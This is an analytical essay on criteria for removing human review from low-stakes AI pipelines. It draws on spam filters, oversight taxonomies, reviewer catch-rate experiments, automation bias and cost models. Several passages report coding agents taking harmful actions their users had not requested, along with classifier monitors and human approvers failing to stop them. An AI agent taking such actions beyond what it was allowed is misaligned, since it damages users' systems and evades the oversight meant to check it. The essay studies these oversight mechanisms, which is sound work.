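# Criteria for removing human review entirely from low-stakes AI pipelines

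## What it means to remove human review from an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is a series of automated steps that takes in items such as posts, payments or documents and produces an output or action for each one. Human review means that a person checks an individual output before it takes effect. Many organisations skip that check where they judge the stakes to be low. Email providers filter junk mail, shops recommend products and ride-hailing companies match drivers with passengers without anyone checking each case first. People disagree about when this is defensible, partly because they use the same terms for different arrangements. A spam filter is a simple example for defining these terms.

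### One comment, from submission to appeal

An imaginary gardening forum uses a filter to hide spam comments. A new member answers a question about pruning an apple tree and links to the shop where they bought their saw. The comment is sincere but looks like an advertisement. The steps below come from software that real sites use.

The filter's input includes more than the comment's text. *Comment check*, the technical documentation for Akismet, a commercial filter that dates from 2005, asks sites for the commenter's IP address, browser details, name, email address and the page they came from, because the filter is less accurate when data is missing. Discourse, a program for running forums, has a newer filter built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sam's guide for forum administrators, *Discourse AI*, lists what this model receives: the comment, up to 500 characters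 of the post it answers, a description of the site, and the author's account age and trust level, a rank earned by taking part. The model also has standing instructions to be strict with unrelated links, and fair to newcomers and to product mentions that suit the topic. It could therefore accept or reject the link to the saw. By default, the filter scans only posts by low-ranking members with no more than three public posts, so it would skip the same link from a veteran.

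Next the filter scores the input. Grav's *Spam Protection* describes forum software that adds points to a post if it contains links, has a new author or was submitted quickly, since programs fill in forms faster than people type. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, compares each new post with spam it recently removed. Its software converts the texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the texts are similar. Discourse's model instead labels the post as spam or not spam and gives a reason.

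A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts without asking anyone. Grav's sample configuration sets it at 30. If the saw comment gets 15 points for the link, 10 because its author is new, and 10 because the author wrote it elsewhere and pasted it in, its total of 35 exceeds that threshold. With a threshold of 40, it would appear on the page like any other comment.

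Discourse then hides the post, silences the author so that they cannot post again, and adds the case to a queue for staff, all before anyone has read the post. If the post opened a new topic, Discourse hides the whole topic too. The author may get an automated notice. One student on a course forum, whose case appears in the support thread *What triggers an account to be put on hold?*, was told that their account was "temporarily placed on hold as a precautionary measure" until a staff member had looked at their recent posts.

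A member who thinks the filter got it wrong can appeal. In Discourse the case is already in the queue, and the author stays silenced until a staff member confirms or rejects the flag. That works if staff know there is a case. In another support thread, *New user auto-silenced with no option to approve?*, an administrator describes a newcomer who pasted in a long prepared post and was automatically blocked, apparently without staff being notified. Staff found out only because the newcomer emailed them. They lifted the block by hand, but the software blocked the newcomer again on the next try.

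### Two kinds of error

The hidden saw comment is a false positive because the system acted on an item it should have left alone. A false negative is an item the system should have acted on but didn't. For example, under Sam's guide, the administrator of a food forum complains that the language model missed a run of posts advertising bogus QuickBooks support lines.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better score reduces both. A higher threshold would have spared the saw but let more bogus support lines through. Stack Overflow used to rely on a blocklist of words and phrases, and engineers struggled to make it block a spammer's phone number without also blocking a programmer's question about how to validate phone numbers. No version of the list did both for long, so the site switched to comparing whole posts.

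The two error rates also have different denominators, since misses are counted against all spam and false positives against all genuine comments. In one month of 2015, Akismet counted 4,167,247,500 spam comments and 145,308,000 genuine ones, and reported missing about 1 spam comment in 10,443. Even at that excellent rate, roughly 399,000 spam comments reached people's sites. The miss rate also doesn't measure false positives. If the filter had wrongly caught 1 genuine comment in 10,000, about 14,500 genuine comments would have been lost, and the miss rate would have been the same.

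### Where a person can stand

"Human oversight" of this filter could mean any of five jobs.

| Job | What the person does | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the filter | Writes the instructions, picks examples of spam, fixes the threshold | Every live comment |
| Reviewing before the action | Reads each comment that scores above 30 and decides whether to hide it | Spam that scores below 30 |
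| Monitoring a dashboard | Watches totals, such as comments hidden per hour, and can switch the filter off | Whether a given hidden comment was spam |
| Auditing a sample | Reads perhaps 200 random comments a month, hidden and published, to measure the error rate | Nearly all the individual errors |
| Hearing appeals | Rereads a comment when its author complains | Authors who give up, or never learn what happened |

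Reviewers get most of the attention because only they can stop a particular mistake before it happens. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly distrusted a computer warning of incoming American missiles. *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017) points out that the people who built the warning system and chose its data could have prevented the false alarm, but that such work never makes the news. Stack Overflow's spam filter depends on similar work. Volunteers flag spam by hand, and the software compares new posts with those examples.

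Discourse's queue doesn't fit neatly into any of the five rows. Staff can check every comment the filter catches, not just a sample, but only after the comment has disappeared. Strictly speaking, Discourse has removed human review and added a later check for legitimate comments caught by mistake. Comments promoting fake support lines that the filter misses enter the queue only if a member reports them.

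A check after the fact also needs someone to carry it out. Gina Cherry, who looked after a teaching site at the City University of New York, reported in CUNY's *Bug #11313* that Akismet was sending genuine comments to the spam folder without notifying administrators. The problem went unnoticed for a few days, and by then there were "quite a few" comments to recover. Singapore's technology regulator, the IMDA, recommends in its 2026 framework for AI agents that organisations regularly audit the human oversight as well as the software.

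### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents classify human oversight of AI by the person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in a case and acts on it. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives the clearest definitions. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person gives the command. With a human on the loop (or over it), the system acts while a person supervises and can take over. With the human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it as it acts. The European Commission's expert group used similar terms in 2019 and, according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, accepted that having a person in every decision cycle is often impossible and not necessarily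 desirable.

More than one of these labels can apply to the same pipeline. Discourse's filter hides the saw comment automatically, with at most a moderator on the loop. Restoring the comment requires a moderator's decision, so that action has a human in the loop.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if its programming requires it. At level 10 it decides and acts without asking or telling anyone. Human review, in the sense of a check before the effect, is present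 up to level 5, and at level 6 it happens only if someone uses the time to check. Discourse's filter is at about level 7, because staff get a queue entry for each catch. A spam folder that the owner has to remember to open is nearer to level 8.

Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate parts of a task, and each can have its own level of automation. For example, a forum can fully automate the gathering and analysis while moderators still approve every removal.

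The scale grew out of systems such as air traffic control, and "the person" in it always means the operator. It leaves out people affected by the system's decisions, such as the gardener with the saw. A filter could move from level 8 to level 7 by alerting moderators to everything it catches, without ever notifying the authors.

### Removing review and removing everything

Full removal means that no person reviews the outputs, audits a sample of them or hears appeals. This is a much bigger step than removing only the reviewer. Akismet's spam filter uses both approaches.

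Akismet, a spam filter for websites, returns one of three verdicts on a comment. The documentation for akismet, a Python library that connects websites to the service, suggests publishing what is not spam, holding spam for a person to look at, and rejecting "blatant spam" with no further review. According to Akismet, WordPress sites keep ordinary spam in a folder for 15 days before deleting it, and the owner can restore a comment in that time. In 2014, after finding that about 80% of spam was bad enough to count as blatant, Akismet added an optional setting that silently discards those comments before they reach the folder.

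A site with that setting on keeps no discarded comments to sample, and an author who complains can at best post the comment again. The owner also can't report these false positives to the filter, because Akismet's *Submit ham (false positives)* requires details of the original comment, which the owner no longer has. This may be sensible for the worst four-fifths of spam. The same owner still keeps a folder for the other fifth, so a site can set a second, higher threshold for removing review instead of making one decision for the whole pipeline.

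Arguments about "no human in the loop" go wrong when the two sides have different systems in mind. PDPC's example of a human out of the loop is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute without anyone approving them, but continuously reviews how the model performs. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise see no need for a human in the loop when a chatbot tells customers where to find a form, but still recommend periodic human oversight. Someone who defends taking people out of the loop may be thinking of Grab, while someone who attacks it may be thinking of comments that disappear without a trace, and they could agree about both cases.

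### Why organisations do it and why others object

Some pipelines handle too much material for people to review. Akismet estimates that reading one month's spam from 2015 at one comment a second would have taken 132 years. Finishing within the month would have required about 7,200 people working 160 hours each. Speed also matters because spam is effective only while people can see it, and Stack Overflow reports that its filter halved the time spam stays up. Human review also requires wages and attention. Discourse's *Sonar's 25 cent solution to spam detection* (2025) describes how the software company Sonar uses a filter to move suspect posts to an area that only administrators can see, so that moderators don't have to deal with a stream of alerts. Some material is also bad for the people who have to read it all day.

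The most obvious objection is that errors a person would have caught will go through. Dinstein and Kim doubt this, since reviewers make mistakes of their own and may simply defer to the machine. Another objection is that if nobody read the saw comment, it is unclear who is responsible for hiding it. The forum's owner chose the filter and the threshold and can answer for that policy, but can explain the decision on this comment only from what the software recorded. The gardener may also want someone to hear them out, which accuracy does not provide, and for weightier decisions the law in some places gives people a claim to such a hearing.

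PDPC proposes that organisations choose the degree of human involvement by the probability and severity of harm. A footnote also mentions whether the harm is reversible, whether people can get redress, and whether involving a person is feasible or meaningful. The two main axes leave out whether a reviewer would have prevented any of the harm. In the forum's case, that depends on whether a moderator who read the saw comment first would have noticed that the filter was wrong. The forum also has to consider how the harm of wrongly hiding a comment compares with the wages and delay of reading them all, and whether anyone will find the mistake and be able to correct it. It needs to check whether anything else depends on the output, such as another system that treats a spam flag as a fact about the member, and whether an audit or an appeal route could show how often the filter errs once nobody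 reads every case. Finally, it has to consider whether a filter approved for spam will be used next year to decide who may stay a member.

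## How many errors human reviewers catch

When an organisation removes a reviewer from a pipeline, it loses only the corrections that the reviewer was making. Suppose the gardening forum has a moderator read every comment that the spam filter wants to hide, and 50 of the next 1,000 are genuine. A moderator who rescues 40 of those 50 is worth keeping, but one who rescues 5 has a catch rate of 10%, and removing them would only raise the number of genuine comments wrongly hidden from 45 to 50. If a moderator also mistakenly releases 20 spam comments for every 5 genuine ones they rescue, the forum may be better off without them.

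Ordinary records aren't enough to calculate the catch rate. If the moderator agrees with the filter 97% of the time, the filter may be excellent, or the moderator may be approving its decisions without reading the comments. Telling these apart requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. The forum could add 100 comments known to be genuine to the queue, marked as spam, and count how many the moderator restores. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published the results of a much larger experiment of this kind.

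### One dangerous command each

The experiment involved Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Traditionally, users saw a prompt to approve an action before it ran. In "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) checks each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

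According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

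The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
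| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The comparison between 13.6% for testers and 89% for auto mode is relevant to a company choosing between a person and an automated check. A company considering removing review usually has an automated check already, so keeping a reviewer helps only when that person catches what the check misses. Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers blocked 6 of them, about 5%. They also blocked 137 that auto mode would have stopped anyway. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

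If the two checks failed independently, one would expect testers to have blocked about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, based on the 13.6% they blocked in general. They blocked six, or 5%. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too. Six is a small number, and a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 2% to 11%, but even the top of that range is below 13.6%.

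All this assumes that people would behave the same way behind an automated check as they did in the study, without one. They could do worse if they trusted the classifier to have dealt with anything serious. They could also do better if the classifier handled most of the prompts, because the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But if people see only the actions that the classifier flags, they will never see the 116 that it didn't flag. Discourse's staff queue has the same gap.

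One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Another is that the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command wiped a disk. The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either check would have stopped a safe one.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model did the grading and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

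The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). That advice is hard to justify given a 5% catch rate, unless people pay much closer attention when they know a change matters. They may well do so, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two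 was better alone (g = −0.23).

The second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep a reviewer, and the average combines two opposite results. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the analysis, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Removing the person would have raised accuracy by four percentage points on the first task and lowered it by 17 on the second. Vaccaro and colleagues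 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work between them. Results varied so much between experiments that the −0.35 average can't be used to predict how a particular pipeline will perform. Vaccaro et al. also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

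In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a reviewer does. But both analyses measure average performance, so a reviewer who introduces a dozen trivial mistakes and prevents one disaster would lower the average despite being worth the wages.

Even a fairly alert reviewer can add more errors than they remove. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors planted by the researchers. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, ranging from 29% of those that were two points out to 55% of those that were four points out, and with 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with these rates checked 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would object to 22 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct outputs. If every objection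 to an error corrected it and every objection to a correct output made it wrong, the number of errors would rise from 50 to 123.

At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are, so the catch rate has to be considered together with the harm each kind does. Still, a reviewer who helped when checking a mediocre filter can do more harm than good when checking a good one, even if the reviewer's accuracy hasn't changed.

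### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The percentages don't carry over to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a deployed product would hopefully be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But these radiologists were competent at the task, and a wrong suggestion was usually enough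 to mislead the less experienced ones.

Reviewers also tend to correct fewer errors when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in medicine, where people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. This is a problem for pipelines, where agreeing usually takes one click and disagreeing requires a reason, a form or an alternative answer.

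Specialists doing their normal work seem to be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias comes from crowdworkers, who earn more by going faster, on tasks in which they had no stake. In the studies that found no bias, all the participants were experts doing the kind of task they do at work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on an identification task. The public switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%.

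*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who worked without it. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, since copying should have made their notes look different, but it doesn't show that they caught its errors.

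These findings are the best reason to think that 13.6% is too low for programmers working on their own code. Surveys of such programmers are less encouraging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who weren't. The survey can't explain why, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve actions without a close look because they haven't been told of the danger.

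Approval fatigue is a simpler explanation. People who get hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless, learn that approving is almost always right. Many then switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that script.

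What reviewers are asked to judge may matter as much as how alert they are. Anthropic found that users reject only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a caught error, and nobody planted bad plans to measure how many users would miss. Still, the contrast shows that people who click through permission prompts are willing to reject something they can evaluate.

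*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies beforehand. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, so the experiment doesn't support replacing review of individual actions with rules set in advance. But people who reviewed actions one by one still explicitly approved most of the overreaching ones.

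### What should follow from a low catch rate

Legal scholars who accept that reviewers perform poorly disagree about the remedy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also concluded that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight reassures officials and the public, who then accept algorithms they should have rejected.

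Green's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness and relied on judges to make up for any flaws. But judges who override such programs often do so in harsher and racially biased ways. Green argues that if the court wouldn't have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

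In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that the law should encourage automation where machines outperform people, require it in some cases, and forbid human intervention in certain circumstances. Aviation rules, for example, already require autopilot where aircraft fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation. Lobel objects that critics count the machine's failures but forget to count the human ones. A fair comparison would cover accuracy, access, opacity, the ease of detecting failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability.

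Green's position is closer to Lobel's than it first appears. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in public and show evidence that people can oversee it, rather than simply remove human oversight. But Green accepts decisions made mainly or even solely by an algorithm if they need little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Hiding spam comes close to meeting both conditions.

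Lobel and Green differ mainly over how good the algorithms are. Lobel counts COMPAS as a success that reduces racial bias overall, while Green considers it a tool whose faults no judge can fix. No general theory of oversight can settle that disagreement. Lobel's argument applies to a pipeline only after someone has shown that the machine does that job better than the people who would otherwise do it, and Lobel assumes this much more readily than an operator should. Green's challenge to the Wisconsin court is the more useful test. If an operator wouldn't run a filter without a reviewer, the filter isn't ready to run with a reviewer who catches only 5% of what it misses.

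Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, similarly argues that only better design can make unsafe AI safe, and that liability should move to the people who design, test and govern it. Tesla's manuals, for example, tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay ready to take over at all times. When drivers or their families sued over crashes they blamed on Autopilot, the company pointed to the driver's duty to supervise the software, and it has defeated most of the lawsuits. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, as though the person would keep all their strengths in that role.

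*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" and compares it to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without anyone having to show what the human does. The paper advises readers to ask what effect the person has and whether any work demonstrates it. This advice leaves open whether the person should stay. A company can provide the evidence by planting errors and publishing the share that reviewers catch, but few do. The same question applies to Anthropic's advice that users should review production changes themselves.

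### Accountability and learning

Defenders of human review can accept all these numbers and still argue that review does more than catch errors. They can say that it makes someone in the organisation accountable for each decision, and that reviewers' corrections help improve the system.

The first half of this reply is weak when the reviewer catches few errors. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the people using the system. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

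A reviewer who spends three seconds on each item in a queue of hundreds can be blamed for a decision but can't explain it and had no say in the threshold. An organisation that wants someone to be accountable can name the person who chose the threshold and has the power to change it, and that person doesn't need to read every item. A reviewer with enough time, expertise and authority to decide differently does provide a kind of accountability that naming this person can't replace, but such a reviewer would probably also catch a reasonable share of errors.

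Automated checks improve when people label examples for them, as volunteers do for Stack Overflow's spam filter. The most valuable examples are the ones the check got wrong, such as the 6 dangerous commands that only the testers blocked. A company that removes its reviewers and puts nothing in their place stops finding out about such mistakes.

Tired reviewers' decisions make poor training data. Anthropic's testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so a classifier trained on their decisions would have had those 910 marked as approved in its training data. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of preference, and recommend that permission systems not treat them as stable preferences. Wilson and colleagues add that a process for helping a machine learn from people isn't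 designed to provide oversight, so evidence that the machine is learning doesn't show that anyone is catching its mistakes in the meantime.

Because good labels are needed, there is reason to pay a few attentive people to label some of the items, which is a different job from approving all of them. A labeller who recognised half of the dangerous commands that auto mode misses would find as many as the testers did while reading about a tenth as much. The labelling could also be done afterwards, so that no agent has to wait for an answer.

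## The cost of errors with and without review

Errors that cost only a few cents each don't justify paying even a careful reviewer, but a single error could be expensive enough to justify paying a careless one. An operator can use six quantities to work out whether review saves more than it costs.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without review, errors cost e·L per item on average. With review, the operator pays k for each check and still loses e·(1−c)·L to the errors that the reviewer misses. Reviewers also overturn some correct outputs. If they do so at a rate f, and each of these mistakes costs M, that adds (1−e)·f·M. Review is the cheaper option when the three costs together come to less than e·L, which simplifies to:

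e·c·L > k + (1−e)·f·M

The left side is the loss an average review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. L is the loss that remains after any later repair, so it is smaller for errors people can find and undo.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under this rule, no error rate justifies a review that costs more than the error would. Factory inspectors have long used a simpler version. They inspect every part if the defect rate exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a defect, and otherwise inspect none.

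### An invented example

Suppose a system is wrong on 1% of items, each review costs $0.30, and reviewers overturn 1% of correct outputs, which costs $2 each time. The expected cost of review is then about $0.32 per item. If reviewers catch half the errors, review pays for itself when an uncaught error costs more than about $64. If they catch only 5%, that threshold rises to about $640. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% of the commands its classifier missed.

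The worse the reviewers are, the easier it is to justify removing them, even where errors are expensive. The table compares the average cost per item, at $200 per uncaught error, with no review, with hurried review that catches 5% of errors, and with careful review that catches 50% but costs three times as much as hurried review.

| Arrangement | Reviewing | Uncaught errors | Correct outputs overturned | Total |
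|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Hurried review | $0.30 | $1.90 | $0.02 | $2.22 |
| Careful review | $0.90 | $1.00 | $0.02 | $1.92 |

An operator who compares only the first two rows will remove the reviewers and save 22 cents an item, but giving the reviewers more time would save 30 cents. If a correct output is worth only $1.50 to the operator, all three arrangements lose money and the system shouldn't be running.

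The catch rate also depends on how long reviewers choose to look, so a low rate can be a sensible response to a system that makes few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time spent, but ever more slowly. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but takes up ten hours if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. By the same formulas, a reviewer who wants to minimise total time should spend nearly nine minutes on each draft if 5% of drafts contain an error, catching 83% of errors, but only 50 seconds if 1% do, catching 15%.

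Checking less when errors are rare is sensible only if the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used only one model as the reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people, but it shows how a system's good reputation could lead a reviewer to catch fewer errors.

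### A million cheap errors

Suppose the system with the 1% error rate handles a million items a day and an uncaught error costs $20. That is well below the $64 at which review would break even if reviewers caught half the errors. Checking everything would cost about $320,000 a day and prevent $100,000 in losses. Yet without review, the system would make 10,000 errors and lose $200,000 every day, or $73 million a year.

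A pipeline can therefore be unacceptable even when review would cost more than it saves. The break-even rule assumes that the pipeline will run and compares running it with and without review. To decide whether to run it at all, the operator has to compare the 20 cents per item lost to errors with what the automation is worth per item, and with other ways of reducing the loss. For example, if engineers halved the error rate, they would prevent the same $100,000 a day in losses as having a reviewer check every item.

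### Reviewing only the uncertain items

The operator can also review only some of the items. A system that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong on 12% of one group of items and almost never on the rest. With a $20 loss per error and reviewers who catch half the errors, review saves more than it costs on any item with more than about a 3.2% chance of being wrong. Suppose 50,000 of the million items contain 6,000 of the 10,000 errors. Reviewing only those 50,000 would cost about $16,000 a day and prevent $60,000 in losses.

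C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The machine gives its most likely answer if the probability that the answer is right exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it rejects the item and leaves it for someone else. This "reject option" depends only on the machine's uncertainty, and a person may do no better on the same items. Later work on "learning to defer" therefore trains the system to predict when a person would do better. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds two practical problems. The experts may be busy, and the system gets their answers late and only for some items. If the system learns only from the items it passes on, it may never detect its mistakes on the others.

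*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Under its rule, an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking a person ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. The formula treats the cost of asking as fixed and doesn't account for the person's own mistakes. Applying it to the invented example would lower the threshold for review from a 3.2% chance of error to 1.5%, and many of the resulting reviews would cost more than they saved.

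Selective human review can improve accuracy over full automation, but this benefit can shrink quickly as models improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people and GPT-4o judge whether statements were true. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of statements worth sending to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Having people decide every case with Sol's help would have lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%.

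These people were online participants, so professional fact-checkers might have added more. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. A gain of 0.4 points is negligible if the mistakes are trivial, but could easily be worth the wages if they include a few expensive ones.

### Why confidence has to be calibrated

Selective review depends on calibrated confidence, meaning scores that match actual error rates. Of the items that a calibrated system scores at 97%, 3% are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the operator in the example will skip reviews that would have been worth doing. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a system that is right 99% of the time could score every item at 99% and be perfectly calibrated without helping the operator choose what to review.

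Language models often misstate how sure they should be of their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to see. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 5 of 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and says so. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions, some with no correct answer among the options. The model still picked an answer to 60% of the questions with no correct option, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

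Good average calibration can hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But in individual conditions it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An operator who trusted the overall figure could send far too many loan applications to human reviewers and far too few comments.

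*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted whether the model would decline to answer much better than whether its answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.75 for declining and about 0.55 for correctness. A measure based on the model's internal probabilities predicted correctness slightly better, at 0.62.

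Even imperfect confidence scores can reduce the amount of human review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of financial document work, aiming to keep errors below 1%. When a tool stated no confidence, people had to review all of its output. When it had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could review only 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries of real filings, however, the confidence scores were almost useless.

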